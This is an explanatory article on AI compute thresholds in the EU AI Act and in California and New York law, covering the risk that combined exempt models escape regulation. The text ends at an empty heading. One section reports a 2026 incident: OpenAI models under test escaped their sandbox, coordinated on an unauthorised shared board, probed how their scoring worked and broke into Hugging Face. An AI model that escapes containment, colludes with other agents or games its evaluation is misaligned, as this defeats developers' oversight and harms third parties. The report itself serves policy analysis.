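# Exemption thresholds for smaller AI models, and the risk that such models combined cause frontier-scale harm

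## How laws separate frontier AI models from exempt ones

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) reserve their strictest duties for a small number of models, identified mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The duties begin above a set amount, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 operations. California sets it at 10^26 and, for the heaviest duties, adds a test of the developer's revenue. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold typically has to assess the model's dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents to a public authority. Smaller models are exempt from those duties, but criminal law, liability for damage and rules on particular uses still apply to them.

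Most models are exempt. Users can run exempt models in large numbers, connect them to other software, or pair them with a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The thresholds do not establish whether such arrangements could cause harm on the scale lawmakers want to prevent.

### Why lawmakers count operations

A model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts its data well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly on decimal numbers, and one such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation). The legal thresholds are based on the total number of operations over the whole of training, not the speed of the computer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed.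 Reaching the EU threshold in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips.

The number of operations used in training is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so companies plan them, and they can calculate the estimate from the planned size of the model and its training data. Scores on tests of dangerous skills are available only once there is a model to test. A regulator who waits for them cannot, for example, require the developer to guard the model against theft during training.

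Capability has also risen with compute. Researchers have found regular patterns, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Lower error tends to improve performance on real tasks, though unevenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

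Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone costs about $7 million for a model at 10^25 operations and $70 million for one at 10^26, assuming an optimistic 2024 rental price for chips. California's legislature included the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier in the findings that open its law, which the AGORA database of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

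Outsiders can in principle check how much computing went into a model, because cloud companies know how much they sell. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that both the EU AI Act and the 2023 US executive order (since revoked) relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

### Working out the number for one model

A standard estimate needs only two quantities:

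C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Roughly two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more when the training software works out how to correct the model.

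Take a model of 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a quarter of the EU threshold and one thirty-seventh of California's. Trained on the same data, a model would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the EU threshold and 1.1 trillion to reach California's. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, puts the main training run of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below California's.

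The estimate is rough. Erben and colleagues compared estimates made this way for 23 models with estimates based on the chips used and their running time, and the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An error of that size would not move the 30-billion-parameter model across the threshold. A developer who estimates 8 × 10^24 for a planned model has reason to count more carefully, because the same error could put that model over the threshold.

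People also disagree about what the sum should include. California includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on selected examples) and other material modifications. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds around one percent and other companies repeat it many times on the same model.

### What falls outside

Low compute is the commonest ground for exemption, but a model or its developer can escape some or all of the frontier duties in other ways too:

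- The developer used fewer operations than the threshold. This holds whatever the model turns out to be able to do, unless the law lets a regulator designate smaller models, as the EU's does.
- The developer is small. In California a company, together with its affiliates, needs more than $500 million in annual revenue before it has to publish a safety framework. A smaller company with a model above 10^26 keeps lighter duties, such as a basic transparency report and the reporting of critical incidents.
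- The model has a narrow purpose. California's law covers only "foundation models", which have broad training data, general output and a wide range of uses. A model that does nothing except predict the shapes of proteins fails that test at any amount of compute.
- The developer released the model openly. Under the EU Act, providers of free and open-source models need not supply certain documentation, unless the model counts as posing systemic risk. California's definitions contain no such exception.
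- The computing happens after training. Neither threshold includes inference compute, the operations that a finished model uses when it runs.

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the inference compute of a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A user can apply inference compute to longer reasoning, repeated attempts or many copies working in parallel without changing the model's legal status.

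### Harm on a frontier scale

California's statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

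Frontier-scale harm here means harm of the size set in the statute, whichever models cause it. The statute itself counts only incidents that involve a frontier model. If a group of exempt models carried out a cyberattack on hospitals and 60 people died, the deaths would exceed the statutory figure, but the event would not meet the statutory definition. The statute addresses combined harm only when a frontier model is involved, and it excludes harm that the model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

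### How exempt models can add up

Different small models can work together by pooling their answers to the same question, which engineers call an ensemble, or by handling successive parts of a job. In a design called Mixture of Agents, several language models build on one another's drafts. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick, Harned singles out this design as a possible challenge to compute-based rules.

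One model can also run in many copies, or attempt the same task many times while a verifier (a test, a vote or a second model) picks the best result. Copies need no further training, so they would add nothing to the total under a rule that summed the training compute of all the models in a system. Under such a rule, four different models of the size worked out above would total 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the EU threshold, but a thousand copies of one of them would still total 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

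A single small model can do more when software around it, called a scaffold, lets it search the web, run programs or operate a specialised scientific model. A user can also combine a small model they fully control with a strong one that stays behind its developer's safeguards and helps with the parts of the task that look harmless.

Distillation and merging both produce a new model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In merging, a developer blends the parameters of several models into one set. The new model has its own training compute total, and the legal question is how much of the original models' compute to include in it. Erben and colleagues would include the compute a larger model uses to supply detailed predictions during the small model's training, but not the compute used to create a standard dataset that other developers could reuse.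 Merging raises the opposite problem, because the models' compute adds up but the capability of the result does not grow in proportion.

How much the exemptions matter depends on whether combining models adds skills that no component has or only makes them more reliable. Repeated attempts, for example, can make a model reliable at something it can already do. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty, and a verifier always recognises a correct answer. Over fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. If the model can never solve the problem, the chance stays at zero however many attempts it makes.

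Division of labour is harder to classify. If one model can write a program and another can find its faults, the pair may finish a task that neither could finish alone, even though each model can do its own step. The group would have a new skill in the full sense if it could take a step that no member could take alone, however many times it tried.

This difference affects what regulators can learn from testing single models. If combining models only makes them more reliable, tests that allow each model many attempts would show in advance what a group could do. If the models divide the labour, testers would have to examine each step as well as the whole task. If combining them produces new skill, tests of single models would miss it, and a threshold that applies to one model at a time could miss it too.

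### The case for a threshold and the case against

Supporters of compute thresholds acknowledge that they are imprecise. Heim and Koessler treat the threshold as an initial filter. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because it correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and none of these links is tight. They therefore argue that crossing the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should determine which safeguards the model needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position and adds that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025)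 similarly accepts some imprecision in exchange for a simple, clean rule.

Much of the argument for thresholds is about cost. Without one, regulators would have to require expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, according to *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece in Transformer. Testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a threshold misses, but it would also require thousands of tests on harmless models, and start-ups would find the tests hardest to afford.

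In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) doubts that compute thresholds separate models well enough to be worth having. Small models improve quickly. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models (those anyone can download), the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent in two years. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters.

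These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws set their thresholds in operations. By C = 6ND, a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 176 billion if it is trained on 22 times as much data, so some of the smaller models that outperformed larger ones may have used as much compute. Her complaint that no government has justified the choice of 10^25 or 10^26 is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler themselves report high uncertainty about how much risk a given amount of compute implies.

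Both papers cite similar estimates that improving a model after its main training run can help as much as increasing its training compute five- to twentyfold. For the 30-billion-parameter model, that would be equivalent to using between 1.35 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold, but the official compute count would hardly change. Heim and Koessler reply that large models also gain from these techniques, sometimes more than small ones do, so small models are unlikely to overtake them. They suggest regulators could also leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten.

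The reply works if the threshold is meant to find the leading models. It works less well if the threshold is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, because a small model that reaches that level is dangerous however capable the leading models are. Erben and colleagues list the choice between these purposes among the questions regulators still have to settle.

Hooker's criticism deals more specifically with combined models. She notes that most AI products are chains of models and other software. When she wrote, no rule made clear whether the compute of the parts should be added together. If it were, a chain might exceed the threshold even though none of its models was powerful or risky alone. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes with the models released each year, and would judge models on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Heim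 and Koessler treat calls to other models as part of the "system", not part of the model whose compute they would count. They want regulators to consider finished systems when choosing the threshold, but the margin they propose is for future improvements to a single trained model.

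## California's threshold of 10^26 operations and its 2026 review

California's legislature has passed two bills that use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. A state department has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the threshold. In 2026, New York rewrote its law to match California's, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also disclosed in 2026 that most of the models it released that year fell below 10^26 operations.

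### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have needed outside safety audits and a way to shut a model down, and would have faced clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The cost test may have been the stricter of the two, because at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, training would have reached $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

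According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill also barred developers from making available a covered model or a "covered model derivative" if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Derivatives included modified copies and copies combined with other software, so putting a frontier model inside a scaffold would not have exempted it. But the derivative clause would not have applied to three exempt models connected by orchestration software, which splits a task and assembles the results, because a derivative had to be based on a covered model.

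Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, fine-tuning would have produced a new covered model from 2027 if it cost more than $10 million and exceeded a computing threshold set by a state agency. According to a print of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the same agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, so California could have moved its threshold without passing another law.

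In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom argued that a focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, summarises his objection as a preference for regulating high-risk models of any size rather than all large models.

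A lawmaker who accepted that complaint could respond by adding dangerous small models to the law or by removing harmless large ones. The experts whom Newsom then asked to study the question did not settle it. Jackson describes their June 2025 report as recommending that lawmakers consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" as well as its size.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Wiener's next bill narrowed considerably in the legislature. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test of $100 million to the definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening start-ups. A later analysis by the same committee lists further changes that addressed opponents' concerns. These raised the revenue figure to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold, independent audits from 2030, and the Attorney General's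 power to adjust a definition by regulation.

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53, which he signed, has the same limit. Its threshold is also harder to correct, because no agency can change it alone. In its defence, SB 53 demands much less of the companies it covers, mostly requiring them to publish and report. The legislature also stated that smaller models might need a separate law later.

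*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the threshold, so a company cannot avoid it just by splitting training into stages. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model even though neither stage reached the threshold alone.

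The rule seems to work less well when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. The statute defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. A second company that downloads the model and adds 10^23 operations of fine-tuning has used about a thousandth of that amount. On a plain reading, it is not a frontier developer, even though more than 10^26 operations went into the model it now offers.

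SB 53 also addresses the combination of models with other software, but more weakly than SB 1047. It defines "deploying" a frontier model to include making it available to others for combination with other software, so a developer who releases a model for that purpose must publish a transparency report. The statute does not require the developer to test what the combination can do.

### The review due by January 2027

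SB 53 has a yearly review in place of the Attorney General's power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Only the legislature can change them.

The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and input from academics, industry, the open-source community and governments. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that a definition will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can check it. A definition based on training compute is simple, and developers can tell in advance whether it will apply, but outsiders can seldom check it because most developers keep the figures secret. Outsiders with access to a model could more easily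 check whether it meets a definition based on test results, but developers couldn't apply that definition before training.

The statute also says that the updated definition of "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and that of "large frontier developer" to developers with ample resources. The department can therefore recommend a lower threshold on the grounds that the best models need less computing than they used to. It would have more trouble justifying a threshold low enough to cover a model well behind the frontier, however dangerous that model was.

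The timetable has made the review harder. The California Department of Technology accepted public input only until 1 June 2026, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The Hugging Face break-in happened six weeks later, and Anthropic published its statement about compute in December, so the public submissions could not have discussed either. The department may still take both into account, because the statute requires it to assess recent evidence. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), lists which companies to cover among the early implementation choices that will shape California's approach for years.

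### New York removes two clauses

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the legislature passed in June 2025, originally went further than SB 53 on derived and combined models. National Law Review describes a version that defined a frontier model as either a model above 10^26 operations with a compute cost over $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model at a compute cost over $5 million.

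The distillation clause would have reached some models far below 10^26. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million pays for roughly 7 × 10^24 operations, about a fourteenth of the main threshold. The 30-billion-parameter model with 2.7 × 10^24 operations would have cost about $1.9 million, so it would have stayed exempt even if its developer had trained it entirely on a frontier model's outputs.

An earlier print from the New York State Senate defined distillation as supervised training of a smaller model, using a larger model or its outputs, to give the smaller model similar or equivalent capabilities. A regulator would have had to decide how similar the capabilities had to be and find out where the training data came from. The same print would have required a developer's safety protocol to describe how the developer tested whether a frontier model could cause more risk if someone modified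 it, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software. Testing would therefore have covered inference compute and scaffolds. The requirement applied only to frontier models, so no one would have had to test a group of small models together.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

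Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the distillation clause and the dollar-cost test, and replaced the test of total spending on compute with the revenue figure of $500 million. The duty to test for combination is also gone from the list of matters that a developer's safety framework must address, as set out in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The phrase "combination with other software" remains in the definition of "deploy" and in an exclusion for harm to which the frontier model did not materially contribute, as it does in California's law.

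| Bill or law | Models covered | Developers with the heaviest duties | Modified, distilled or combined models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of covered models | Derivatives covered, including copies combined with other software |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million | The developer's later training counts towards the total |
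| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 (New York) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | Distilled models covered |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 (New York) | Over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million | The developer's later training counts towards the total |

The two states' laws still differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the threshold, and New York's reporting rules have no such provision. New York's legislature also left out the finding that models from smaller companies may become a catastrophic risk. Starting in 2028, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services will publish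 a yearly report in which it can recommend changes to the law.

Illinois has joined California and New York with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument for the laws' duties, which let developers write their own frameworks, but it does not support the threshold in California and New York, which is itself a detailed rule and has not changed.

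### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers that could connect to the outside only through a service for fetching software packages. The models found a flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.

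KQED reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" among the models involved. Bloomberg reported that there were three in total. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working with tools) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first said that the models had been looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

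The incident is strong evidence that many copies of a few models can pool their work on a real attack without a person directing them. It is weaker evidence of how much the pooling helped, because the attack may have needed fewer agents than took part. A fair test would have to give one agent the same time and tools. The models also were not small. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the strongest models of mid-2026, so the incident provides little evidence of what hundreds of copies of a much weaker model could do.

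According to KQED, OpenAI had no duty to tell California about the break-in, because SB 53 requires a report only when an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

Three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury, or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. This fourth kind excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would then have to show both deception and the increase in catastrophic risk.

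None of these reasons involves compute. Even if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the harm requirement could still have kept the break-in out of the state's reports. If they were trained with fewer, OpenAI would not have had to report even a fatal incident. Lowering the compute threshold would not have made this incident reportable unless California had also changed its definition of an incident.

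### The November 2026 recommendations

Newsom responded to the break-in and similar incidents at other companies with an order in September. He asked state agencies how to require outside evaluators and a "kill switch", and how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Its recommendations are not binding unless the legislature turns them into law.

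The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* would address the weakness in incident reporting by requiring wider reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also let officials order an emergency shutdown and have licensed auditors test models. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which is a different quantity from the training compute of any one model.

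Neither that list nor the main proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include a new value for the 10^26 threshold. The governor's office promises baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Read literally, those standards would also apply to developers of small models, which would remove part of the exemption. UA.News, relaying the Anadolu news agency, describes the same standards as binding on major developers of advanced models. If that is right, the legislature will still need to define "major" and "advanced", and the existing thresholds are the obvious candidates.

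The state can also sue developers, regardless of any threshold. CalMatters noted that, in the same week as the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit can compensate for damage or deter it, but it starts after the event, and SB 53 was meant to give the state information earlier.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, questioned the threshold on 4 December. He said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, some far fewer, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that outsiders generally overestimated how much computing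 Anthropic used.

If he is right, SB 53 covers the company but not many of its models. The safety framework that a large developer must publish needs to cover only its frontier models, and the transparency and incident reports are also about frontier models. A Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would need none of these, even if it were the most capable model in the world.

An analysis quoted in Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* projected that about 30 models would exceed the law's threshold of 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. McCandlish's statement makes the number of covered models a poor sign of whether the law covers the best ones, though the projection could still be right because other developers may train with more computing power.

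The disclosure has serious limits, though. McCandlish gave no total for any model, and "most" could include many small releases and only a few leading ones. He also did not explain how Anthropic had counted operations. SB 53's count includes reinforcement learning, so a company that counted only the initial training would report 8 × 10^25 for the model in the earlier example, although its total under the statute is 1.1 × 10^26. Anthropic may well have included everything, but no outsider has checked.

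According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave the same figure on the same day, but this adds little confirmation because it comes from the same company. His other data are more useful. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower error than its o3 model, but scored 137 while o3 scored 149. Kaplan attributes such differences to reinforcement learning.

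These figures weaken one step in Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute, the step from prediction error to capability. They are weaker evidence against SB 53's own measure, which also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. To judge that measure, the Department of Technology would need each model's total training compute as well as its scores, but Anthropic has published only the scores and prediction errors.

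Claiming to need less computing than its rivals is good publicity for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted. But McCandlish's conclusion would also burden the company. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, and he expected that change to affect it more than most competitors.

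He also said that reliance on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This would be true if OpenAI's models had used fewer than 10^26 operations. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, so the claim needs support from OpenAI or the state. KQED's explanation, that the incident did not cause the kind of harm the law covers, does not depend on how much compute the models used.

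### Missing frontier models and missing small ones

Anthropic's disclosure concerns frontier models that fall below a threshold because their developers train them efficiently. Newsom's veto message concerned small models that might be dangerous despite being far from the frontier. SB 53 exempts both kinds, but a change that covers one may not cover the other.

A lower threshold could be enough to cover efficient frontier models. At 10^25, the law would cover a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and the revenue test would still protect small companies from the heaviest duties. The yearly review exists for this kind of correction. The threshold would need correcting again as training became more efficient, and the Department of Technology would need better figures than companies now publish.

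The 30-billion-parameter model would remain exempt at a threshold of 10^25 operations, and so would any number of copies of it. A threshold low enough to include that model would also include many ordinary ones, and its developer could still be exempt under the revenue test from publishing a safety framework. Changing the threshold would not affect narrow-purpose models, which SB 53 leaves out at any amount of compute.

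The 2026 evidence is also uneven. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, efficient frontier models already fall below the threshold. The Hugging Face break-in shows what a large group of frontier models can do with their safeguards off, but neither case involved a group of small models.

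## The European Union's tiers and its power to designate smaller models

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for its strictest duties, but it also imposes some duties on much smaller models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can apply the strictest duties to individual models below the threshold, a power that no agency in California or New York has.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

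### Three levels of duty

The Act's model rules apply to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this ability is hard to check, the Commission considers a model probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text.

Developers typically use about 10^23 operations to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data, but the Commission's examples vary widely. A model with 600 million parameters meets the 10^23 threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, falls short at 7.5 × 10^22. The draft guidelines had proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that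 its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups and that the Act should not cover them.

The Commission recognizes that the test can misclassify models in both directions. It does not consider a model that only transcribes speech to be general-purpose, even if training took 10^24 operations, but it does include an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23.

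| Level | Usual test | Provider's duties | Duties that remain for an open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not general-purpose | 10^23 operations or fewer, or a narrow set of tasks | None under the rules for general-purpose models | None |
| General-purpose | Over 10^23 operations, and generates language, images or video | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | Copyright policy and training summary |
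| General-purpose with systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | All of the above, plus model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | All |

The 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at 2.7 × 10^24 operations, falls in the middle tier. Its provider has to document how it trained and tested the model, but does not have to look for dangerous capabilities.

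### How a provider can rebut the presumption

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts.

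The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and the top-level duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The provider cannot rely on having made the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to meet the duties rather than a reason to be exempt from them. Even if the Commission accepts the provider's argument, it can still designate the model later.

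Because models are compared with the most advanced ones, the standard rises over time. A provider with a model at 2 × 10^25 operations has a better case for leaving the top level each time a competitor releases a more capable model, even though its own model is no less capable than before. This suits a rule meant to supervise the frontier better than one meant to catch every dangerous model.

A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations also has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models. But until the Commission adopts benchmarks or other indicators alongside the compute threshold, the model's provider has no duty to notify it, and the Commission has to find such models itself.

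### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a smaller model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must conclude that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. In the text adopted in 2024, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, the Act lists seven criteria for the decision:

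- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as the cost, time or energy used
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access
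- the number of registered end users.

The first three criteria would usually count against designating a small model. The fifth could cover a small model that performs poorly alone but well in a scaffold with search and programming tools. The last two could cover a small model built into a popular product. Reach may be easier to prove, because the Commission can count users without showing that the model rivals the most capable ones.

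However, the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so reach alone does not determine whether a model is designated. The Act also defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider of a popular but mediocre model could argue that the model lacks such capabilities and therefore poses no systemic risk. The Commission could reply that Article 51 explicitly offers impact as an alternative to capability, and a court would have to decide between the two readings.

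The number of registered users is also a poor measure of how widely people use an open-weight model, since anyone with a copy can run it without registering with the developer. None of the criteria mentions other models that work alongside the one being assessed. The Commission could perhaps treat those models as tools, but it would still be designating a single model.

The top-level duties apply once the Commission informs a provider of the designation. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

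### When the open-source exemption ends

An open-source provider in the middle level is exempt from the two documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, it must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use.

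Many models that people call open do not meet these conditions. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access, hosts the model only on a site that shows paid advertisements, or collects users' personal data for anything except security. The provider may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate.

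An open model loses the exemption when it enters the top level, through either its compute or a designation. Below that level, the exemption leaves the Commission without information about the models that are easiest for others to copy and combine. The provider of an open model at 9 × 10^24 operations does not have to prepare the technical documentation that might reveal a reason to designate it. However, the Commission can download and test the model, which it often cannot do with a closed one.

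### What counts towards 10^25

The Commission's general rule for the upper threshold is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This includes the initial training, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

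Developers can leave out publicly accessible synthetic data because nobody can reliably tell it from other public data. They can also leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

The estimate may be wrong by up to 30 percent, so a provider could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was as high as 1.17 × 10^25. However, the provider has to keep monitoring the total as training continues.

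*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, which appeared before the guidelines, pointed out that the Act did not make clear how to count the compute of a model that reuses another model below the threshold. The guidelines partly resolve this. The Commission now counts the original model's compute if the developer reuses its parameters, for example as the starting point for a larger model, but not if the developer reuses only its outputs.

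### The one-third rule

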